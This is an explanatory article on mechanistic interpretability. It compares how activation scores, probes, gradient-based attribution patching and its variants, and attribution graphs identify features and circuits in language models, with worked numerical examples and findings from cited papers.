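# Comparing methods that find features and circuits in neural networks from different kinds of evidence

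## What are features and circuits, and what kinds of evidence are there for them?

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study the computations inside a neural network to explain how it produces its behaviour. They look for features and circuits. A *feature* is a direction in the network's internal activity that they take to stand for something, such as "this text is in Turkish". A *circuit* is a subset of the network's components, and of the connections between them, that they claim carries out a task. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) say that their team at the AI company Anthropic first finds the features, then describes how they interact to produce the output.

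There are several methods for each step, and they rely on different evidence. Two methods often select different features from the same model, so deciding which selection to trust requires knowing what each method measured.

### Inside a language model

The networks are mostly transformers, the architecture behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector, or list of numbers, for each token. This vector is called the *residual stream*. Each layer computes something from it and adds the result back, using two kinds of components. *Attention heads* move information between token positions, and *MLP blocks* (multi-layer perceptrons) transform the vector at each position separately. The model then turns the final vector into one number, called a *logit*, for every token in its vocabulary. A higher logit makes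 a token more likely to be the next one.

An *activation* is any value or vector that the model computes while processing an input, such as the residual stream after layer 5 or the output of one attention head. Each component adds its output to the residual stream, so the stream at any layer equals the original token vectors plus the outputs of all earlier components, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*. Researchers can therefore speak of a single component's contribution, although the sum leaves out a rescaling step called layer normalisation.

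### Features, latents and sparse autoencoders

Single neurons, the individual coordinates of an activation, make poor candidates for features because many of them respond to several unrelated concepts. A common explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which says that a model encodes more features than it has dimensions, so features have to share neurons. Barez and colleagues stress that this is still a hypothesis for large language models, but it has led researchers to look for directions, meaning fixed combinations of neurons. Projecting an activation onto a direction gives one number, the strength of the feature on that token. Some concepts do not fit on a single direction, and the survey lists examples.

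Authors disagree about how much evidence is needed to call something a feature. Barez and colleagues require a feature's activation both to predict a concept and to influence behaviour related to that concept. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, call any subspace of the model's representations a feature and use further evidence to determine what it means. Their definition is safer when methods conflict, because it can be used without assuming that evidence from activations and evidence from interventions will identify the same direction.

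Most candidates now come from a *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), a small network that learns to rewrite an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, write the decomposition of an activation x as

x = x̂ + ε(x) = Σᵢ fᵢ(x) vᵢ + b + ε(x)

Here x̂ is the SAE's reconstruction, each vᵢ is a direction of length one, fᵢ(x) ≥ 0 is the amount of that direction in x, b is a constant vector, and ε(x) is the error, the part of x that the reconstruction misses. Training rewards a small error and penalises the use of many directions at once, so most of the fᵢ(x) are zero on any given token. The dictionaries have more entries than the activations have dimensions. Marks and colleagues trained SAEs with 64 times as many for Pythia-70M, a small open model, and used published SAEs with 8 times as many for the larger Gemma-2-2B.

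A *latent* is one entry of the dictionary, with its direction and its activation on each token. Ameisen and colleagues call the entries of their own dictionaries "features", but it helps to keep the two words apart, because a latent is a product of the SAE's training and only a candidate feature of the model. Joshi and colleagues point out that very different sparse decompositions can do about equally well on the training objective, so a good reconstruction does not establish that its latents are the units the model uses. Researchers also need to account for the error term. Marks and colleagues severely disrupted the model when they removed the errors of the residual-stream SAEs from their circuits.

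A *transcoder* is a related network that takes the input of an MLP block and predicts the block's output from a few active latents, whereas an SAE reconstructs its own input.

### Circuits as graphs

A model's computation forms a graph. The *nodes* are the model's components, and the *edges* are the connections that carry one component's output to another. A circuit is a part of this graph.

Researchers choose how large a part of the model each node represents. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, used whole attention heads and found a circuit of 26 of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small. Marks and colleagues used both SAE latents and SAE errors as nodes, so that the graph accounted for the whole activation. The graphs of Ameisen and colleagues contain transcoder latents, input tokens, error terms and possible outputs, and an edge gives the direct linear effect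 of one node on another for a single prompt. Because these graphs describe a substitute model in which transcoders replace the MLP blocks, the team tested the graphs' predictions by altering the corresponding directions in the original model. The results generally matched the predictions qualitatively, with some deviations.

Circuits also differ in scope. The circuit Wang and colleagues found covers a task, averaged over many sentences, whereas an attribution graph covers one prompt. Two circuits for "the same behaviour" can therefore differ because of their scope, regardless of the evidence used to find them.

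### A task with a measurable output

To say that a component matters for a behaviour, researchers need to measure the behaviour numerically. Much of the literature does this using *indirect object identification* (IOI), a task that Wang and colleagues introduced.

In the IOI task, for example, the model reads "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to". The correct next word is "Mary", the name that occurs only once. The *logit difference* is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John", so it is positive when the model favours the correct name.

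Wang and colleagues measured a mean logit difference of 3.56 in GPT-2 small across 100,000 such sentences, and the model gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one 99.3% of the time. A difference of 3.56 on a single sentence makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John".

The sentence above is the *clean* prompt. Experiments pair it with a *corrupted* prompt, which has almost the same wording but changes the information the task depends on. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) built eight kinds of corrupted prompt for IOI in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods. In one kind, the giver is a third person ("Bob gave an apple to"), so no name occurs twice and there is no single right answer. In another, the giver is Mary, so the right answer becomes "John".

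The choice of corrupted input affects which components behave differently from how they do on the clean prompt. A component that detects whether a name has been repeated should behave differently on the clean prompt and the Bob prompt. On the Mary prompt, a name is still repeated, and only its identity and position have changed. Mueller and colleagues therefore say that the corrupted input largely defines the task.

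### Interventions and faithfulness

In an *intervention*, we change an activation while the model runs and then measure the output. *Ablation* removes an activation's contribution by replacing it with a fixed value, usually zero or a mean. *Patching* replaces the activation with the same component's activation on another prompt, typically the corrupted one. *Steering* adds a multiple of a direction v to an activation h, giving h + αv, where α sets the strength.

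The value that replaces an activation in an ablation is the *reference value*, and it affects the result. Wang and colleagues found that replacing activations with zero gave noisy results, perhaps because later components rely on the average activation as a constant. They instead used the mean activation over sentences with three unrelated names. A head ablated this way still passes on that there is a name in a certain position, but not which name it is.

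Ablation also gives the standard test of a circuit. The researcher ablates everything outside the circuit and checks how much of the performance is left. Marks and colleagues and Mueller and colleagues both define this *faithfulness* as

faithfulness(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

where m is the score on the task, such as the logit difference, C is the circuit, M is the full model, and ∅ is the model with every component ablated. Suppose the full model scores 3.5, the fully ablated model 0.5 and the circuit 2.9. The faithfulness is then 2.4 / 3.0, or 0.8. A value of 0 means that the circuit recovers nothing beyond the fully ablated model, and 1 means that it matches the full model's score.

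Faithfulness figures from different papers are not always comparable. Wang and colleagues measured faithfulness as the difference between the two scores, which was 0.46 for their circuit. They also reported that the circuit achieved 87% of the model's performance, but this percentage would match the ratio above only if the fully ablated model scored zero.

The ratio can also exceed 1. GPT-2 small has heads that make the right name less likely, and a circuit without them may do better at the task than the full model. Whether that is desirable depends on the purpose, so Mueller and colleagues report two summary scores over a range of circuit sizes, one for high performance and one for closeness to the full model's behavior.

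### Four kinds of evidence

The easiest evidence to collect comes from **activations**. The researcher runs the unaltered model on many inputs and records which activations vary with the behaviour. A ranking of features on this basis is called an *activation score*. Wang and colleagues used a similar method to study attention heads that they suspected of copying names to the output. Across 500 samples, the more strongly such a head attended to a name, the more its output pointed towards that name, with a correlation above 0.81.

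**Gradients** measure how fast the output would change if an activation changed slightly. Multiplying the gradient by the difference between a reference value and the activation gives an *attribution score*, which estimates how the output would change if the reference value replaced the activation. These scores are fast to compute. As Marks and colleagues explain, the simplest version scores every node in a graph from two forward runs of the model and one backward run.

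With **interventions**, the researcher makes the replacement and measures its effect. Each component or group tested needs at least one further run, so testing tens of thousands of latents takes a lot of compute. Wang and colleagues patched the heads of GPT-2 small one at a time along their direct paths to the output. Only a few heads in the last layers had a large effect, some positive and some negative.

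**Comparison with chance** takes a score from one of the other methods and estimates how high it would have been anyway. This estimate, a *statistical baseline*, may come from a random control, a simpler method, or a *null distribution*, which is the set of values the score takes when the effect is absent by construction, for instance after the researcher has shuffled the labels. Wang and colleagues computed how often the output of their name-copying heads, translated into tokens, had the input name among the top five. The figure was above 95% for those heads and below 20% for an average head, which served as a simple control.

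The need for such checks grows with the number of candidates. A test at the 5% level would pass about 800 of 16,000 unrelated latents. Joshi and colleagues warn that even well-designed metrics can give high scores to structure that is no better than a random control, and they cite work in which automatically written descriptions of latents scored well on random structure.

### What each kind of evidence can support

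An *estimand* is the exact quantity that a method is meant to estimate. Two methods with different estimands can return different features and both be correct. Joshi and colleagues ask researchers to name their estimand, and they sort estimands by the three rungs of Judea Pearl's causal ladder: association, intervention and counterfactual. Evidence from one rung does not establish a claim on a higher one. Their running example is a model's refusal of harmful requests.

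**Association.** A researcher labels each prompt in a set by whether the model refused, then tests whether the activation h at some layer helps predict the label y, meaning that p(y | h) differs from p(y). If it does, the researcher can say that refusal is decodable from that layer. This doesn't show that the layer computes refusal, or even that the model represents refusal there, because an earlier layer might encode some other concept that affects both h and the refusal.

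In an **intervention**, the experimenter sets the activation to a chosen value h̃ and compares the resulting rate of refusal, p(y | do(h := h̃)), with the ordinary rate. The "do" means that the experimenter imposed the value. If the rates differ, changing this activation changes refusal under the conditions tested. This does not show that the activation is *the* refusal mechanism, since other parts of the model might have the same effect, or that the effect extends to new jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into complying).

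The last question is **counterfactual** and concerns a single event. For example, if a jailbreak worked on a particular prompt, what change in the activation would have made the model refuse? The answer holds only for that run. Applying it to other inputs requires a structural model, which describes how the variables inside the network depend on one another.

Joshi and colleagues argue that patching alone is not enough to support a counterfactual claim about a language model. The model is deterministic until it samples a token, so anyone can rerun a prompt with one activation changed and see how the output differs. But a patch can also alter how the rest of the network processes the variable, they say, and a counterfactual has to specify what stays fixed. In their view, most claims that the field calls "counterfactual" are actually interventional.

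They also ran a pilot study of such language, covering 186 claims from 50 papers. Roughly half of the claims could be read as stronger than the evidence supported. They coded the claims based on verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates", which some authors use out of habit, so the figure reflects loose wording at least as much as mistaken belief.

Gradient scores are hard to place on a single rung of the ladder. Joshi and colleagues class gradient-based attributions to input features as associational, because computing them requires no intervention. But Marks and colleagues use attribution scores to estimate how much the output would change if a node's value were replaced with its value from another prompt, which is the effect of an intervention. The quantity they estimate belongs on the second rung, but they compute the score from the unaltered model, so its accuracy depends on how well it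 approximates the intervention's effect.

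## What can activations show about a feature?

Activation scores take little compute, cover every latent in the dictionary, and don't require choosing an intervention or a reference value first. In *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) needed about ten minutes on a laptop to run 300 prompts through GPT-2 small and record 24,576 latents, and under thirty seconds to score them all. However, the scores do not show whether the model uses a latent to produce the behaviour.

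### Scoring one latent

A latent has an activation on every token, so the researcher first reduces its activations on each prompt to one number, z. Moghadasi and Ghaderi averaged over the last three tokens. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, took the maximum over all tokens, which preserves a single strong activation that an average would dilute.

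Each prompt also gets a label: y = 1 if the behaviour occurs and y = 0 if it does not. The simplest score is the *difference of class means*:

Δ = z̄₁ − z̄₀

Suppose a latent has activations of 2, 4, 6 and 8 on four prompts where the model fails a task, and 0, 2, 0 and 2 on four prompts where it succeeds. The mean activations are 5 and 1, so the difference between them, Δ, is 4.

This score depends on the latent's scale, and some latents have much larger activations than others. *Cohen's d* corrects for this by dividing by the spread within the classes:

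d = Δ / s, where s² = [(n₁ − 1)s₁² + (n₀ − 1)s₀²] / (n₁ + n₀ − 2)

Here n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of prompts in the two classes, and s₁² and s₀² are the variances of z within them. In the example, the squared deviations from the class means add up to 20 for the failures and 4 for the successes. Dividing the total of 24 by 6 gives s² = 4, so s = 2 and d = 2. By convention, a d of 0.8 or more counts as a large effect.

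The correction can greatly change a ranking. In Moghadasi and Ghaderi's data, the two latents with the highest d had nearly equal values, 2.93 and 2.90, although their mean differences were 10.1 and 0.75.

*Welch's t* divides the same difference by its standard error:

t = Δ / √(s₁²/n₁ + s₀²/n₀)

In the example, t = 4/√2, or about 2.83, which gives a p-value of about 0.046. This is the probability of a t at least this far from zero if the true class means were equal. Unlike d, t grows with the number of prompts, so a very small difference becomes significant in a large enough sample. *Latent space projections and atlases* (2025), a brain-imaging paper, notes that with 300 samples, a correlation just above 0.11 is significant but explains only about 1.2% of the variance. An effect size is therefore worth reporting next to each p-value.

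The *correlation* r = cov(z, y) / (s_z s_y) is 0.76 in the example. It can also be used when the behaviour is a quantity, such as a logit difference, rather than a yes-or-no label.

A *linear probe* is a classifier trained to predict the label from the activations. For a yes-or-no label it usually has the form

p(y = 1 | h) = σ(w · h + b)

where h is the vector of activations, w holds one coefficient per entry, b is a constant and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If the entries of h are latents, the researcher can rank them by the size of their coefficients.

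These scores are closely related. A least-squares probe on a single latent has the slope cov(z, y) / var(z), which is 1/7 in the example. Guo, Li and Chen (2026) point out in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* that rescaling the correlation gives this slope, as does rescaling the difference of class means when the label is binary. But the rescaling differs between latents, so the scores can rank them differently. If a probe uses many latents and two of them always fire together, it can divide the weight between those two in any proportion, so a small coefficient does not mean that a latent is unrelated to the behaviour.

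### Testing thousands of latents

Testing 24,576 latents at a threshold of p < 0.05 would produce about 1,229 false positives if none of them mattered. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests, so each latent needs a p-value below about 0.000002.

The *Holm–Bonferroni* method is slightly less strict but also keeps the probability of even one false positive at or below α (usually 0.05). The researcher sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with α/m, the second with α/(m − 1), and so on. The procedure stops at the first p-value above its threshold, and only the latents before it count as significant.

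The *Benjamini–Hochberg* method limits the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false positives among the latents it accepts. The researcher ranks the m tested latents from smallest to largest p-value, finds the largest rank k at which the p-value is at most kq/m, where q is the acceptable share of false positives, and accepts the first k latents.

With five invented p-values and α = q = 0.05, the thresholds are:

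| Rank | p-value | Holm threshold | Benjamini–Hochberg threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.004 | 0.0100 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.011 | 0.0125 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 0.020 | 0.0167 | 0.03 |
| 4 | 0.035 | 0.0250 | 0.04 |
| 5 | 0.600 | 0.0500 | 0.05 |

Bonferroni accepts one latent, Holm two and Benjamini–Hochberg four.

Holm suits a study that will interpret each significant latent individually. Moghadasi and Ghaderi chose it because they planned to compare every hit with its published description. Benjamini–Hochberg suits a shortlist for further testing, where a few false positives do little harm, and Guo and colleagues used it to select candidates for their interventions. Researchers can also report which results pass a stricter correction. *Wavelet Scattering Transform for Interpretable Schizophrenia Biomarker Discovery and Classification* (2026), a study of brain recordings, selected measurements with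 Benjamini–Hochberg and listed those that also passed Bonferroni as especially strong.

Holm's guarantee holds however the tests depend on one another, while the standard proofs for Benjamini–Hochberg cover independent tests and certain forms of positive dependence. This difference matters for SAEs because latents often fire together. Permutation tests, which recompute the scores after shuffling the labels, can account for this dependence.

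All of these corrections deal with chance. They do nothing about a latent that tracks something else that happens to accompany the behaviour.

### An audit of GPT-2 small

Moghadasi and Ghaderi looked for latents that fire differently when GPT-2 small fails at indirect object identification. They generated 300 sentences from four templates, with eight possible objects to give, such as "a drink" or "the keys". The first word the model wrote was the correct name on 239 prompts, or 79.7%, and only these counted as successes. Wang and colleagues' figure of 99.3% came from an easier test, which required only that the correct name be more probable than the wrong one, even if some other word was more probable than both.

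The SAE read the residual stream at the input to layer 8. Of its 24,576 latents, 146 passed the Holm-corrected Welch test, and 105 had an absolute d above 0.8. About 96% of all latents had a d between −0.2 and 0.2.

The top latent, number 17,491, had a mean activation of 10.28 on failures and 0.18 on successes. Its label in Neuronpedia, an online catalogue of latents, is "cryptographic keys". It barely activated except on the 45 prompts in which the object was "the keys". The latent was detecting the word "keys", and GPT-2 small failed 42 of those 45 prompts (93.3%) but only 19 of the other 255 (7.5%). When the researchers left out the "keys" prompts and repeated the tests, only 5 latents passed, down from 146. Some of that drop comes from having just 19 failures left, but it suggests that most of the 146 were related to one object.

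They then trained classifiers to predict failure and measured the AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random failure above a random success. Random guessing gives 0.5. Under five-fold cross-validation, the AUC was 0.927 with the 100 highest-ranked latents, 0.933 with all 24,576 latents, and 0.929 with the raw 768-dimensional activations. The SAE made the signal easier to name but did not improve the prediction. The AUC was 0.839 with the top latent alone and 0.837 with the top ten, so the next nine seem to have carried the same information about "keys".

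Removing latent 17,491 did not reduce the failures. When the researchers subtracted its contribution at every token position of the 45 "keys" prompts, accuracy fell from 6.7% to 4.4%, or from three correct answers to two. This is evidence against the latent alone causing the failures at this layer. A group of latents could still cause them together, since the researchers did not ablate the other 145 significant latents, and nine other latents had a d above 2.6. The researchers also suggest that the computation may already have gone wrong in an earlier layer.

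Finally, they repeated the audit with five random seeds, which changed the sample of prompts. The failure rate on "keys" prompts stayed between 75.0% and 93.3%, but latent 17,491 ranked first in only one of the five runs. In the other four, the top latent was another member of the original top five. The order within such a closely matched group depends on the sample, so the group is a more reliable finding than which latent ranks first.

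The audit covers one small model, one layer and one task, but Ma and colleagues found the same kind of confusion on a larger scale. They compared activations on reasoning and non-reasoning text in 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, and kept the 100 latents with the highest d in each. Then they inserted a few of each latent's most strongly activating tokens into text that contained no reasoning. This activated between 45% and 90% of the latents. For the rest, a language model wrote non-reasoning text that activated them and paraphrases of reasoning that did not. No latent met the team's strict criteria for a reasoning feature, which required it to stay active under any rewording that kept the logic intact.

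### Descriptions from the most activating text

Researchers often interpret a latent by reading the passages on which it activates most strongly. To do this for thousands of latents, they give the passages to a language model, which writes a short description of each latent.

*Circuit Insights* (Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues, 2025) identifies several weaknesses in this approach. An activation shows which token a latent fires on, but a different token may have caused it to fire. One latent in Gemma-2-2B often fired on words such as "and" or "the" in texts about anatomy, so the describing model had to guess the topic from the surrounding text. The examples that activate a latent most strongly may also come from only one of its several uses, and they can fail to show how it affects the output. Another latent fired on "on" and certain verbs, but its main effect was to make the model write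 phrases such as "the basis of".

The team built two alternatives for transcoder latents. *WeightLens* uses the learned weights to find tokens that should activate a latent, directly or through earlier latents. It then runs each token through the model on its own and keeps those that activate the latent. *CircuitLens* traces an activation back through the attention heads to the earlier tokens that contributed to it, and hides the rest of the passage. It groups passages with similar contributing components before a language model describes them. The full version also includes the output words that the latent influenced.

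They scored the descriptions with four measures that rely on a language model. *Clarity* is high when new text written from the description activates the latent. *Responsiveness* is high when the latent activates more strongly on matching text than on other text, and *purity* when it activates mainly on matching text. *Faithfulness* measures whether changing the latent's activation changes the output in the way the description implies, which is different from the faithfulness of a circuit.

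The table averages the reported scores over ten layers of Gemma-2-2B. Each pair of rows is a separate comparison, and in the second pair both methods used the same text.

| Source of the description | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights (WeightLens) | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.54 | 0.04 |
| Activations only | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.04 |
| Circuits (CircuitLens, full version) | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.64 | 0.03 |
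| Activations only | 0.43 | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.04 |

Using weights and circuits made descriptions clearer in every layer. Using weights alone reduced purity, probably because weights miss activations that depend on context. It also produced a validated description for only 32.7% of the latents in Gemma-2-2B, 58.8% in GPT-2 small and 25.4% in Llama-3.2-1B. CircuitLens still depended on plenty of text. Its average purity was 0.45 with about a hundredth as much text, sampled across all activation strengths.

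None of the methods did well on faithfulness. The team attributes this to redundancy in the model, which limits the effect of changing one transcoder latent. Clearer descriptions of what triggers a latent did not make its effect on the output easier to predict.

### What a model encodes and what it uses

Researchers encountered this problem with probes before SAEs were common. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) examines whether an accurate probe reveals something about the model or has just learned the task. Its *control task* gives each word in the vocabulary a random label, which a probe can learn only by memorising it. *Selectivity* is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

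They tested this on parts of speech in ELMo, an earlier language model. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, for a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5 points. The two probes were almost equally accurate on the real task, but the neural network's accuracy was weaker evidence about ELMo because the network could memorise so much.

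*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects to the design of control tasks. A control task gives "love" one fixed label, although the word can be a noun or a verb, so the task may be unrealistically easy. Barez and colleagues still present selectivity as the check on a probe's accuracy. Memorisation is less of a concern for a difference of class means tested on separate data. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) uses this method, with both random directions and shuffled labels as controls.

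High selectivity still doesn't show that the model uses the information. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested this by removing information about a property from the activations of BERT, another language model, and measuring how well BERT could still predict words. To remove the information, they trained a linear probe for the property, projected out the directions the probe relied on, and repeated this until no linear probe could do better than guessing the most common label.

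A probe identified the starts of phrases with 85.1% accuracy, compared with 59.3% for guessing, but removing that information barely changed word prediction accuracy, which went from 94.0% to 94.2%. A probe identified broad parts of speech with 92.3% accuracy, and removing that information reduced word prediction accuracy from 94.1% to 61.9%. Removing the same number of random directions reduced it only to 89.7%, so the loss did not come only from deleting dimensions.

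In these tests BERT could see the word it had to predict. When the researchers hid the word, removing information about where phrases start lowered accuracy by 0.8 percentage points, and removing information about where they end lowered it by 1.5. A finding that a model does not use some information therefore applies to the task and layer tested.

Guo and colleagues give a general reason why activation scores cannot settle the question. Natural prompts show how the output varies only within the range of activations they produce. An intervention can move an activation outside that range, where two models that agree on every observed prompt may respond differently.

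Activation scores can still suggest candidates for interventions, but their ranking shouldn't be treated as final. In *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, Liu, Wang and Zou (2026) steered Gemma-2-2B with the 100 latents that ranked highest on several such scores, including differences in mean activation and firing frequency. They then kept the top 50 and drew the other 50 at random from ranks 50 to 150. Some of the 32 mixed sets steered better than the original 100. With 32 attempts, those improvements could be luck, but adding more latents in order of rank didn't reliably help either. The success rate first rose, then levelled off or fell.

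## What can gradients show about a feature?

Gradients cover what the model computes after a latent fires, so a researcher can use them to estimate the effect of an intervention without carrying it out. Activation scores compare the latent with a label and leave out this later computation.

### From a patching effect to an attribution score

Let a be the value of an activation on the clean prompt, a′ the reference value that would replace it, and m(a) the resulting score on the task, such as the logit difference. The effect of patching is

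I = m(a′) − m(a)

Measuring the effect of patching takes one run of the model for every activation. On a prompt of 1,024 tokens, the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla has 2.7 billion neurons to patch, counting each neuron once per token (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024, *AtP*).

A first-order Taylor expansion avoids these runs by replacing the curve m with its tangent at a:

m(a′) = m(a) + (a′ − a) · ∇m(a) + remainder

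Here ∇m(a) is the gradient at a. Subtracting m(a) from both sides and dropping the remainder gives the attribution score:

Î = (a′ − a) · ∇m(a)

Suppose a latent's activation is 3 on the clean prompt and 1 on the corrupted one, and the gradient is 0.5. The score is (1 − 3) × 0.5 = −1, so patching should lower the logit difference by about 1. For an attention head, a and a′ are vectors, and the dot product sums the contributions of their coordinates. Researchers call this procedure *attribution patching*, or AtP.

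The error is the dropped remainder. When a is a single number, the error equals ½(a′ − a)² times the second derivative of m at some point between a and a′. It is zero if m is a straight line, and it tends to grow with the square of the change. Attribution scores are therefore most reliable for small changes, but patching often makes large ones.

Researchers then average the estimates over many prompt pairs. Kramár and colleagues take the absolute value of each estimate before averaging, so they rank components by the typical size of their effects. Averaging first would use the same gradients but rank components by their net effects. For example, if a component is estimated to raise the score by 2 on half the prompt pairs and lower it by 2 on the other half, its average is 2 with absolute values and 0 without them.

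### Scoring every edge in three passes

Attribution patching computes the parts of this formula with two forward passes and one backward pass. The forward pass on the corrupted prompt gives a′ for every component, and the forward pass on the clean prompt gives a. The backward pass starts from the clean score and applies the chain rule layer by layer to compute the gradient for every component at once.

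Syed, Rager and Conmy, in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, used the same approximation to score edges, and pruned the edges with the lowest scores. This is *edge attribution patching* (EAP). For an edge from component u to component v, the score is

Î(u → v) = (z′ᵤ − zᵤ) · ∇ᵥm

where zᵤ and z′ᵤ are the outputs of u on the clean and corrupted prompts, and ∇ᵥm is the gradient with respect to the input of v. The formula relies on the residual stream being a sum. If a researcher replaces u's output only where v reads it, v's input changes by exactly z′ᵤ − zᵤ. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges, according to Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, so patching them individually would take 32,491 runs per prompt pair instead of three passes.

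A component's node score is the sum of the scores of its outgoing edges, because the gradients along those edges add up to the gradient at its output. A head with two outgoing edges, scored +3 and −3, therefore has a node score of 0. Ranking by node would discard this head, even though ranking by edge would keep both connections.

The highest-scoring edges may not form a circuit, because they may not connect to one another. Hanna and colleagues selected edges with a greedy search, which gave more faithful circuits than taking the top-scoring edges. They then removed any node left without incoming or outgoing edges.

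### Gradient and attribution

The gradient and the attribution score can rank two latents in opposite orders. Suppose the task score is m = 2a + 0.5b. Latent a is inactive on both the clean and corrupted prompts. Latent b has an activation of 6 on the clean prompt and is inactive on the corrupted prompt.

| | Gradient | Change in activation | Attribution score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent a | 2 | 0 | 0 |
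| Latent b | 0.5 | −6 | −3 |

Latent a has the larger gradient because the output would respond strongly if the latent fired. But it did not fire, so it contributed nothing. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) makes a related distinction for input features between raw gradients, which capture sensitivity to small changes, and gradient × input, which multiplies those gradients by the input. That product is the attribution score for a reference value of zero, with the sign reversed.

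The gradient alone is useful for finding latents that could change the output, for example through steering, but it doesn't show whether those latents ever fire on text like the prompt. The attribution score estimates how much a latent contributed on this prompt, compared with its reference value. If a latent that detects names is equally active on both versions of an IOI sentence, its attribution score is zero, even if the model could not do the task without it.

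### When the gradient is flat

The tangent gives a poor estimate of the change in output if the curve is flat at the clean activation and steep further along. For example, the output might be a sigmoid, σ(a) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵃ), of an activation that moves from 4 to −4. At 4 the sigmoid is *saturated*, meaning close to its maximum of 1, and its gradient is only 0.0177. The attribution score is −8 × 0.0177, or about −0.14, while the true change is σ(−4) − σ(4), or about −0.96.

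*Integrated gradients* fixes this by averaging the gradient along the path from 4 to −4. Five equal steps have midpoints at 3.2, 1.6, 0, −1.6 and −3.2, where the gradients are 0.038, 0.140, 0.250, 0.140 and 0.038. Multiplying their average, 0.121, by the input change of −8 gives about −0.97. The estimate approaches the true value as the number of steps increases, because the integral of a function's derivative is the change in the function.

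Hanna and colleagues combined this idea with EAP in a method called *EAP-IG*. Its score for an edge is

Î(u → v) = (z′ᵤ − zᵤ) · (1/n) Σₖ ∇ᵥm(x′ + (k/n)(x − x′)), for k = 1, …, n

where x and x′ are the token embeddings (the vectors that enter the first layer) of the clean and corrupted prompts. The method runs the model on n blends of the two prompts and averages the gradients. The team used n = 5, which in theory makes it five times as slow as EAP.

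EAP-IG blends the inputs, whereas the sigmoid example changed the activation directly. As the input changes, so does every activation in the model, and not necessarily in a straight line. EAP-IG therefore doesn't converge on the effect of patching one edge, even with very many steps. Marks and colleagues instead interpolate the activation of each node, which follows the intervention more closely but takes longer in deeper models. Hanna and colleagues found that the two methods performed similarly.

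EAP-IG also works with KL divergence, where EAP always fails. Some researchers measure the effect of a patch by the KL divergence between the original and patched output distributions. This measure applies to any task because it doesn't require naming a right and a wrong answer. On the clean prompt, the two distributions are identical, so the divergence is at its minimum of zero. Its gradient is therefore also zero, and EAP gives every edge a score of zero. EAP-IG avoids this problem because it uses gradients from the blended prompts, which are nonzero.

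### Two other corrections

AtP\*, the method of Kramár and colleagues, targets two causes of false negatives. Patching the top-ranked components easily catches false positives, but a component that wrongly scores near zero may never be patched. One cause is saturated attention. A head that already gives almost all its attention to one token has a gradient near zero, like the sigmoid. AtP\* recomputes the attention weights exactly for each replaced query or key (the vectors that determine where a head attends) and uses the gradient only for the rest of the model. The other cause is cancellation. Suppose a component has a direct effect of 10 on the output and an indirect effect of −9 through a later layer, for a total of 1. If the gradient overestimates the indirect effect by 10%, the score is 10 − 9.9 = 0.1, a tenth of the true value. AtP\* runs one extra backward pass per layer, each time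 blocking the gradient through that layer, and averages the absolute scores. Blocking the layer that carries the indirect effect gives a score of 10, which raises the average.

Relevance patching (RelP), from Rezaei Jafari and colleagues, keeps the change in activation but replaces the gradient with a coefficient from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older method that passes the output back through the network using a separate rule for each type of layer. The rules for attention and layer normalisation treat the attention weights and the divisor as constants. GELU, a function common in MLP blocks, multiplies its input x by a factor between 0 and 1 that depends on x. At x = −0.75 its output is −0.17 and its gradient is almost zero, so an ordinary attribution score misses the rise of 0.17 that comes from replacing x with 0. RelP holds the factor at its current value of 0.227 and gets 0.75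 × 0.227 = 0.17, which is exactly right. But if the reference value is −2, the true change is +0.12 and RelP's rule gives −0.28. RelP is therefore not a better Taylor approximation in general, and the case for it is mainly empirical. The team used 100 pairs of IOI prompts to compare RelP with attribution patching, which takes the same amount of compute. For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, the correlation with the results of patching was 0.006 for attribution patching and 0.956 for RelP.

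### Attribution graphs and what they hold fixed

To build an attribution graph, researchers change the model being analysed so that the linear estimate becomes exact. Ameisen and colleagues replaced the nonlinear MLP blocks with *cross-layer transcoders*, whose latents read from the residual stream at one layer and contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. They also fixed the attention patterns and the layer normalisation divisors at their values on the prompt, and added error terms so that the substitute model's output matched the original's.

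The edge from latent s to latent t then has the weight

A(s → t) = aₛ · w(s → t)

where aₛ is the activation of s and w(s → t) is the gradient of t's input with respect to aₛ. It is an activation multiplied by a gradient, as in gradient × input. Because everything between the two latents is now linear, the edges into t add up to its total input. If three edges have weights of 3, 2 and −1, the input to t is 4.

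Because the attention patterns are fixed, the graph can show what information an attention head moved, but not why the head attended to that token. In one example, the model completed an acronym for "The National Digital Analytics Group", and the word "National" had almost no influence in the graph. The team suspects that the word mainly affected where the heads attended. Their follow-up interventions also kept the attention patterns fixed, so they could not detect this kind of effect.

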